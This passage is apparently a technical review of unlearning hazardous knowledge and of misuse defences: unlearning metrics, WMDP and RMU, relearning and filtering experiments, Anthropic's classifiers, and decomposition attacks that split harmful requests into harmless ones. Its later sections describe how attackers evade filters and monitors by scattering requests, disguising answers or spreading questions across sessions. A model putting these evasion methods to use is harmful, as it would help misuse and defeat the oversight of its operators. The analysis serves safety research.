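Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that the score can improve while a model forgets nothing. They report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so zero is the best possible score and −1.3 is the pass mark. After they used gradient ascent to try to make a Llama 3.1 model forget two authors, its score rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but in the examples they printed, the model still gave the original answers word for word. The score improved because the test uses reworded answers. With the original wording, it was −31.05. The model fails either way, but a researcher comparing methods might mistake the increase for progress.

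A model can also score well by producing nonsense. When Cho and colleagues had models forget 20 authors, one method scored nearly perfectly, but the resulting model answered a question about an author's father by repeating the word "the". The truth ratio compares the probabilities of a few prepared answers and doesn't measure what the model would write.

Cho and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called FADE, which uses answers that the models generate themselves. Let $p_r$ and $p_u$ be the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to an answer $x$. For each question,

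$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right].$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model rarely gives the retrained model's answers, and the second is large if the retrained model rarely gives the unlearned model's answers. The researchers estimated each term from 100 answers per question. Two retrained models differ slightly because of chance in training, so the researchers used the distance between two such models as the target.

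None of the five unlearning methods reached the target, and two of them moved the model further from it the longer they ran. The answers about the author's father show why. A retrained model has no information about him, so it makes a plausible guess. One such model gave the answer that he was a professional videographer a probability of about 30 per cent. The five unlearned models each gave that answer a probability of less than one in a million. Instead, they produced gibberish, refusals or other answers that the retrained model would almost never give.

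Like TOFU, FADE requires a retrained model, and it covers only the questions that the researchers choose.

TOFU tests models on the same questions they were trained on, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025) adds reworded questions. It also checks how reliable the existing scores are. *UnlearningSoup* follows its advice by combining four measures into a score that rises as the model forgets more. But such a score can be higher for a model that is less likely than a retrained one to give the right answer, and this difference can itself reveal information, as it did when models avoided the secret numbers.

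### Traces of unlearning

Suppose a model makes up plausible details about most strangers but produces nonsense when a user asks about Anna. The user can infer that the company had her record and removed it, even without learning what it said. That inference exposes her to the same harm as tracing.

Cho and colleagues found a clear case of this in image-generating models. A model retrained without Van Gogh's paintings consistently responded to requests for his style with a different but recognisable one. Models that had unlearned Van Gogh produced images with no particular style. One unlearning method scored 100 per cent on the usual test, in which a classifier checks that the images no longer look like Van Gogh's. But the FADE distance between the model it produced and the retrained model was 209, compared with 108 before the unlearning and about 2 between two retrained models.

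Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that an attacker may be able to identify what a developer removed from a language model even when none of the removed knowledge can be retrieved. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves lasting traces in models' internal calculations and in their answers, even to questions unrelated to the forgotten material. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses such traces to identify copies of a model. Its method makes the model unlearn a few chosen responses, so the owner can later recognise a copy because it gives those responses unusually low probabilities.

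A trace does not prove that the forgotten material is still in the weights, but other evidence suggests that it often is. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that models that appear to have forgotten material regain their original behaviour after a small amount of further training. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore distinguish unlearning, which makes a model match a retrained one, from suppression, which only stops a model from producing certain answers. By that standard, TOFU is at least designed to test unlearning, while WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, measures suppression.

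## Hazardous biology in a model anyone can download

Suppression offers little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals. For knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, the natural simulator is a reference model trained without the hazardous material.

### A condition for released weights

Let $M$ be the released model and $R$ the reference model. Let $T$ be any further training that stays within a stated budget of text, steps and computing time, and let $s$ be the share of a set of hazardous questions that a model answers correctly. The released model meets the condition with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every such $T$,

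$$s(T(M))\le s(T(R))+\varepsilon .$$

Both models receive the same training, so the comparison leaves out whatever that training teaches. Suppose someone trains both on biology papers and the released model then scores 70 per cent. If the reference model scores 68, the released model's weights held almost no extra knowledge before this training, whereas a reference score of 35 would mean they held a great deal.

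If the training budget is zero, the condition compares the two models' answers without further training. The condition becomes stricter as the budget grows, because it covers more kinds of training. Like the limit for copyright, it restricts only how much better the released model can do than the reference model, since nobody is harmed if the released model does worse. Formal definitions of unlearning are stricter because they require the model's weights to be close to those of a retrained model.

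Nobody appears to have published the condition in exactly this form. The closest is a requirement that Deeb and Roger (2024) set out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Writing $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the requirement is

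$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0 .$$

This test is the same as swapping a secret in a prompt, except that the fact is in the model's weights. It suits only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

### WMDP and RMU

Most research on removing hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The public version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores 25 per cent on average.

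Questions about actual weapons would have helped attackers, so the specialists asked about related knowledge, such as techniques a weapon-maker would need first. To check that this was a fair substitute, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

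The same paper proposed an unlearning method now known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It adjusts the weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations that text $x$ produces at one layer of the model, and $h_0(x)$ those it produced originally. Training minimises

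$$\mathbb E_{x\in H}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in G}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $H$ is a collection of hazardous text, $G$ is ordinary text, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of each part. An early version, called CUT, steered the activations towards those of a model told that it was a novice in the subject.

CUT reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. A larger model, Yi-34B, dropped from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent in biology and from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent on MMLU. Both models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology, which the researchers had not meant to remove.

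Two further tests seemed to confirm that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations picked the right answers barely more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusals was tried on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT did not stop people from restoring the knowledge in open models, and recommended it mainly for models that a company hosts.

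### Retraining on some facts brings back others

A relearning test trains an unlearned model further and measures how quickly the lost knowledge returns. The result can be hard to interpret, because training on hazardous text may teach the model the facts from scratch. Deeb and Roger avoided this by dividing a set of unrelated facts into two groups, retraining the model on one group and testing it on the other. The year of one historical event, for example, can't be inferred from the year of another. If the second group of facts also returns, the model must have retained them through unlearning.

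Researchers made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts with three methods, including RMU, and chose settings that reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. They then retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The facts came from three collections: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For every method and collection, the unlearned model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

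A fourth collection, of made-up people's birthdays, served as a control. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest after retraining on some of them, so the retraining barely helped. That model is a reference model in the sense of the condition above.

Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. This time, two of the three methods left it with less than 35 per cent of the original's accuracy, roughly what guessing would achieve. Facts taught in a recent round of training therefore seem easier to remove than facts from the original training. Tests such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts first, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous biology.

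The method cannot prove that knowledge is absent, because an unlearning procedure might hide each fact differently. To test how much this mattered, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 per cent. The method also needs separate facts, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as planning an experiment.

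Knowledge can return even when the further training has nothing to do with biology. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, which lowered its WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent. They then trained it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life sciences removed. The score rose to 78.3 per cent, compared with 84.0 for the original model after the same training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six methods, including RMU, each tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising the keywords in a prompt, or to damage the model badly.

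### Why a score at chance is not enough

Researchers still commonly judge unlearning by how close the WMDP score comes to 25 per cent while the MMLU score holds steady, as in *UnlearningSoup*. But a model gets the same WMDP score whether it has lost a fact or can no longer express it. RMU disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, which is enough to spoil its answers without erasing the knowledge it would need to answer correctly.

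A reference model might not score 25 per cent either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right. A model with no hazardous knowledge could do the same. For their own tests, they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

A model could match the reference model's answers perfectly and still contain hidden knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes models trained to behave like one that never learned the unwanted material, yet attacks could still bring out their old capabilities. The condition for released weights therefore has to cover further training, because comparing answers alone is too weak a test.

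That paper proposes distillation as a remedy, in which a new model learns by imitating an existing model's outputs. If the existing model has unlearned something, its outputs contain little of it, and the new model never receives the old weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that the distilled model can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments stopped at 500 million parameters and 500 steps of hostile training. A developer also has to pay to train a second model.

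### Building the reference model by filtering

If a developer removes the hazardous text before training, the released model is its own reference model. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, and a small classifier selects which of the others to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a final phase. The two-stage process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

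The filtered models scored at chance on a form of the biology test that hides the alternative answers. With the alternatives visible, they scored somewhat above chance but below an unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss on MMLU subjects outside biology or on tests of everyday reasoning.

They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, redirects activations on hazardous text, as RMU does. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

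O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 steps as a large budget, because someone equipped to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain, since experts would have to collect or write it. Their models were also weak. Even the unfiltered one scored about 50 per cent on WMDP biology, compared with 83 per cent for Qwen3.5.

Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the right abstract. This does not violate the simulator-based condition, because the abstract is side information that a reference model would get too. But a filtered model can still help a person make sense of papers they have already found. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this,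 but no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make true facts harder to learn. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the test scores. They suspect the false texts still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What a filter misses

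A filter has to judge hundreds of millions of documents using little compute on each. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier finds 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. If a training set contained a million hazardous documents, such a filter would miss 20,000 of them, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks.

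Hazardous passages may also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, their stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the training text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced each one.

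The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does. To match the largest model with placeholders, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered one. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, it needed about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. The placeholders slightly lowered their performance in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects.

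Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, but the model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies used different subjects and measures, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much text, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced missed text against wrongly removed text. How well filtering withstands further training probably depends heavily on how many passages the filter misses.

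The experiments with placeholders suggest that a model can learn when to refuse questions about a dangerous subject without understanding it, contrary to one objection to filtering. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. It seems to have learned to recognise text unlike anything it was trained on. Models trained with whole documents removed did worse and refused many ordinary questions too.

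### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model read the hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to parts the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserved a few components in every layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology and trained it on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved components. For articles labelled as something else, the program switched those components off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved components to zero.

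A mislabelled article does less damage with this method than with filtering. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the components reserved for Spanish, because these had already begun to specialise. The method needs about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million. By this measure, deleting the components worked about as well as leaving the articles out of the training data.

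*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each layer has a large core and a small extra module for each restricted subject. Each piece of training text has a label that determines which modules the text can change. After training, the developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules produces 16 versions of the model. The developer could publish the core alone and give approved laboratories versions that include restricted modules.

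Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues tried to move knowledge within existing models. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the router selected more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training concentrated the hazardous knowledge in the copies, which they then deleted. Finally, they used RMU on the hazardous knowledge that remained.

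For Qwen3.5, the process lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent and the MMLU score from 82.4 to 77.2. The paper's main claim is that 250 million tokens of ordinary training raise the biology score only to 42.8. But in that test the developer trained the model with the extra experts still in place and deleted them afterwards. Anyone who downloads the published model lacks those experts and can only train what is left. Jin and colleagues also tested this case. The table gives WMDP biology scores as percentages.

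| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Extra experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Extra experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after ordinary training without the extra experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU on the original model, then ordinary training | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary training returned the scores almost exactly to their levels before RMU. The training probably undid the RMU and left only the effect of deleting the experts. The deletion did lower the scores, since they stayed about 16 points below those of models treated with RMU alone. But Qwen3.5 still scored 63.0 per cent, keeping about two-thirds of its original advantage over guessing. The training contained no biology, so a person who trained the model on biology would probably recover more.

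### Knowledge a model can work out for itself

All these methods begin with a decision about which knowledge to remove, but *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model could reconstruct hazardous knowledge by combining harmless facts. The facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments, such as strangers' birthdays, can't be reconstructed this way. A laboratory method follows partly from general principles, so a capable model that understands those principles may be able to fill in missing steps.

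The simulator-based condition permits this if the reference model can do the same, so a developer also needs to know how well the reference model itself answers hazardous questions. If it answers them well, removing the listed texts was not enough.

Text outside the list can teach a model more than it appears to. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. They also cite evidence that a passage can improve a model's grasp of a subject without stating any of the relevant facts. A classifier built to detect those facts would miss such a passage.

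The developer could respond by removing more, but the neighbouring knowledge is valuable. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that vaccine research depends on the same virology as work on dangerous pathogens. In Jin and colleagues' biology experiments, the losses already fell mostly on neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline in the score.

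The benefit of removing more is also uncertain. Shilov and colleagues tried a stricter filter that discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens instead of 85 million, so knowing the neighbouring subjects had reduced the text an attacker needed by at most about 8 per cent. But a model of that size can do very little reasoning, and the reduction might be much larger for a model that could plan its own research.

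Nobody has settled which biology to remove from a model. Li and colleagues divided biology into general knowledge to keep, expert knowledge to remove, and dangerous details that the removal was meant to block. O'Brien and colleagues adopted the WMDP benchmark as their target and left the question open. Modules that a developer can switch on and off might help, because they would let the developer test several choices without training a new model for each.

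Some critics conclude that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to cut out cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that making hazardous knowledge harder to recover would still stop most attackers, who have limited money and skill. They put more trust in external checks on requests and answers to protect against recombination. A company can run these checks on a model it hosts, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

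## Harmful answers assembled from harmless ones

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights private and can check every request and answer, so it can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop users from getting it out. Developers do this with refusal training and with filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Both usually work on one request or answer at a time, so a user may be able to combine many acceptable answers to work out something the model would refuse to tell them.

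### Rewarding safe answers

Refusal training has traditionally taught models to judge a user's intent from the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this approach is. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method called safe completions, which judges the answer instead. During training, graders give each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

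$$r=h\cdot s .$$

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the safety rules has $s=0$ and gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with $s=1$ and $h=0.1$ gets 0.1, while a safe general overview with $h=0.6$ gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the rules allow. For illegal activities, the test is whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Because the two models differ in many other ways, a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in their safety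 training is a cleaner test. On the biological prompts, the smaller models were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions was more helpful.

The graders score one final answer at a time, so the reward does not fall if several safe answers add up to something dangerous.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic adds filters called Constitutional Classifiers to its models. It trains them on machine-written examples based on a set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which checked prompts and answers separately. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

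*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past such separate checks by scattering a request through a long prompt or having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's newer classifiers read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A linear probe first checks every exchange. It needs very little computing because it calculates a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already produced. Only the most suspicious 5.5 per cent of exchanges go on to a second classifier, which needs more computing.

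Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. The attackers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious flaw is a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
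|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The savings are large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the newest system were as weak as the previous one, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also found methods that worked against the two-classifier system on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

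Filters like these have a major advantage over removing knowledge from the weights, because the company only has to recognise a dangerous answer when one appears, rather than decide in advance which parts of biology are dangerous. The model can still help with vaccine research, and the company can correct a mistake in the filter without retraining the model. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the filter blocks about one request in 2,000, and some of those are presumably harmful.

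Cunningham and colleagues call their classifiers practical and effective, but acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually develop new methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

### Measuring what an observer infers

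Suppose a company will build a factory in one of four towns, and its AI assistant must not reveal which. The assistant refuses to name the town but answers ordinary questions about the project. One answer mentions a railway station near the site, which rules out the only town without a station. Two more answers rule out two more towns. Anyone who has read all three answers now knows the site, although a filter that checked each answer separately would not have blocked any of them.

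Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, call someone who does this an inferential adversary. They measure success by how much the observer's belief in the forbidden answer changes. If the observer gives that answer a probability of $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise in belief from 0.25 to 0.9 gives $0.9\ln 3.6\approx1.15$ nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. The measure multiplies it by the final belief because an observer who is only 0.9 per cent sure of an answer can do little with it, so the larger rise counts a hundred times as much.

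This measure compares the observer with their own earlier self, whereas a simulator-based definition compares the model with a system that has only the permitted knowledge. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an observer who knows little biology questions a model about a hazardous method, and their belief in the right answer rises from 0.25 to 0.9. If the same questions to a reference model without the hazardous knowledge would have raised it to 0.8, the extra leakage is only

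$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}\approx0.11\text{ nats}.$$

The other nine-tenths of the 1.15 nats came from biology that anyone may learn.

Measuring leakage relative to what the observer already knows is more useful for finding out how much a model helps a particular person, and it needs no reference model. But it counts ordinary teaching as leakage, and the same conversation gets a higher score when the observer knows less. The simulator-based definition avoids both problems but permits any harm that the reference model could also have enabled.

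### Testing inference from permitted answers

Glukhov and colleagues tested inference with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxies for hazardous knowledge. They chose questions that safety filters would block if asked directly. A small language model played the observer and could send up to six simpler questions to a much larger model behind several filters before answering the original question.

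The 2024 version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, has the clearest figures. It compares inference with PAIR, an existing automated method for writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the average leakage in nats.

| Observer and subject | Inference | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
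| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Inference also triggered the filters less often. With Mistral as the observer in biology, the filters flagged 0.34 exchanges per attack on average, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The difference in leakage for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant.

The 2025 version extended the test to 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity, and to more models. Inference still worked after the larger model had undergone RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. RMU had reduced its biology score from 81.9 to 44.2 per cent. The observer may have recovered knowledge that RMU had only hidden, or may have needed only general biology. A reference model could have distinguished these explanations, but the study did not include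 one.

The models in these experiments are now old, and the multiple-choice format made the observer's task easier. An observer with four choices can succeed by ruling out three of them, as in the factory example, but someone planning a laboratory procedure has no list of options. The observer also failed to infer the answers to purely factual questions, such as the value of a particular quantity, because asking simpler questions did not help.

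### Information censorship

To limit inference, Glukhov and colleagues propose a condition called information censorship. A system meets it for $k$ answers with limit $\varepsilon$ if the expected leakage is at most $\varepsilon$ for any $k$ questions and any starting beliefs in a stated set. Checking every combination of questions is impractical, so they give a rule for deriving the limit for many answers from the limit for one. If each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$, the rule limits $k$ answers to

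$$k\varepsilon+\text{a term for dependence between the answers}.$$

They add that if the true answer to the forbidden question completely determines the model's replies, the second term is zero and leakage simply adds up.

The factory example shows that this rule is wrong. Suppose the assistant answers only three questions, each ruling out one wrong town. Any one answer raises the observer's belief in the right town from 1/4 to 1/3, a leakage of about 0.096 nats, so the rule limits the total to 0.29 nats. But all three answers together raise the belief to 1, a leakage of $\ln4\approx1.39$ nats. The gap is smaller when averaged over the factory's possible locations, as in the proof, where the leakage is 0.35 nats and the limit is 0.22.

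The last step of the proof wrongly treats a sum over forbidden answers as if it covered every possible answer. The measure is designed to exclude what the observer learns about permitted answers, since a company has no reason to worry if someone becomes convinced of a harmless falsehood. But ruling out permitted answers is one of the main ways to infer a forbidden one.

The additive rule does hold for the ordinary measure of information, which covers all the possible answers. By that measure, each of the three replies carries 0.56 nats about the site, so together they carry at most 1.69 nats, more than the 1.39 needed to identify it. A company could therefore limit the ordinary information in each answer instead, but this stricter limit would block more harmless information.

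### Random silence

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that meets the limit for a single answer. A program passes on the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns nothing, where

$$t=\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{leakage of the most revealing answer}}\right).$$

If the most revealing answer leaks 1.15 nats and the limit is 0.115, the program lets one answer in ten through and withholds the rest. It decides without looking at the answer, so its silence reveals nothing about the secret. An ordinary refusal can reveal something, just as a model that avoids a number can reveal a secret in its prompt.

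If users get no value from silence, the mechanism leaves the system with only a fraction $t$ of its usefulness, or a tenth in this example. Someone who repeats a question ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. To keep the total for a hundred such attempts below 0.115 nats, the program would have to pass on only one answer in a thousand. The company would also have to count attempts by person, since a user with several accounts could start afresh with each.

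To set $t$, the company must know the most revealing answer to any possible question, for every forbidden subject and every starting belief in the set. Filters are attractive partly because they do not require this knowledge. Random silence is therefore more a proof that the condition can be met than a practical design.

Another theorem shows that any system that meets the condition must sometimes be less useful. Let $F$ be the answer to a forbidden question, $U$ the answer to a legitimate user's question, and $Y$ the system's reply. Writing $H$ for uncertainty and $I$ for information,

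$$I(U;Y)\le\varepsilon+H(U\mid F)+I_{\text{permitted}}(F;Y).$$

The left-hand side is what the user learns. The term $H(U\mid F)$ is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the user's question. The last term is what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

If a local builder needs to know where the factory will be, $U$ and $F$ are the same and $H(U\mid F)=0$. The builder can learn only the small amount $\varepsilon$ and whatever the reply reveals about the other towns. If a job applicant asks about the company's holiday policy, knowing the site would not help answer the question, so the theorem imposes no real limit. The unavoidable loss therefore falls on people whose questions overlap with forbidden ones, such as researchers who study a pathogen to develop a vaccine. Applying random silence to every request is much more wasteful,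 because it withholds the holiday policy as often as the site.

### Watching whole conversations

A less drastic defence is to watch for harmful patterns across several requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested programs that read a conversation as it develops and score how suspicious it is. Its benchmark of about 6,200 conversations includes some in which a user splits a harmful task for an AI agent into innocent-looking steps.

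One of the best of these monitors read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's latest action. It caught 94 per cent of the harmful conversations while flagging no more than 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A monitor that saw only the latest message caught 78 per cent, so the earlier messages helped.

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would be far too high for a public service. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, the monitor would catch 94 of the 100 harmful ones and raise up to 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic's newest classifier, by comparison, would refuse about 500 requests in a million. These monitors would have to become much more selective, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the benchmark's harmless conversations resemble the harmful ones more closely than ordinary traffic does.

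The monitors were also poor at identifying when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first warning came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the point when the user's goal was completed. Monitors that judged the agent's actions met this standard in 33 to 50 per cent of harmful cases, and most of their other warnings came too early. An early warning can still prevent harm, but it may also interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong. When the agent refused the first harmful step, most of the monitors still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations.

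A language model wrote all the conversations, and none came from attackers trying to evade the monitors. The tasks also ended in a visible act, such as sending a message, but someone who only wants information can combine the answers on their own computer, where the company cannot see the result.

### Questions spread over several sessions

A user can also ask each question in a new conversation. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 harmful goals and newer models than Glukhov and colleagues had used. A model without safeguards turned each goal into five neutral questions. Eight other models answered them separately, and the first model combined each set of answers.

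The eight models answered 90 per cent of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8 per cent but partly refused another 19.2 per cent. Its combined answers were still among the most useful for the harmful goals, so the answers it partly refused often contained enough usable information. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give more useful answers than smaller ones.

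Other language models judged usefulness by comparing pairs of combined answers, and some of these judges often disagreed. The comparisons show which models' answers helped more, but not how much they added to what the combining model could produce alone. The study therefore supports the earlier finding that separate harmless answers can help with a harmful goal, but it does not replicate the earlier measurement of leakage.

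Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why better models might be riskier. Let $R$ be the probability that a combined answer is forbidden. Let $R^*$ be the same probability for an ideal model whose answers exactly match the patterns in the training data. If $\Delta_i$ measures in nats how far the real model's answers to question $i$ differ from the ideal model's, then

$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\Delta_i}.$$

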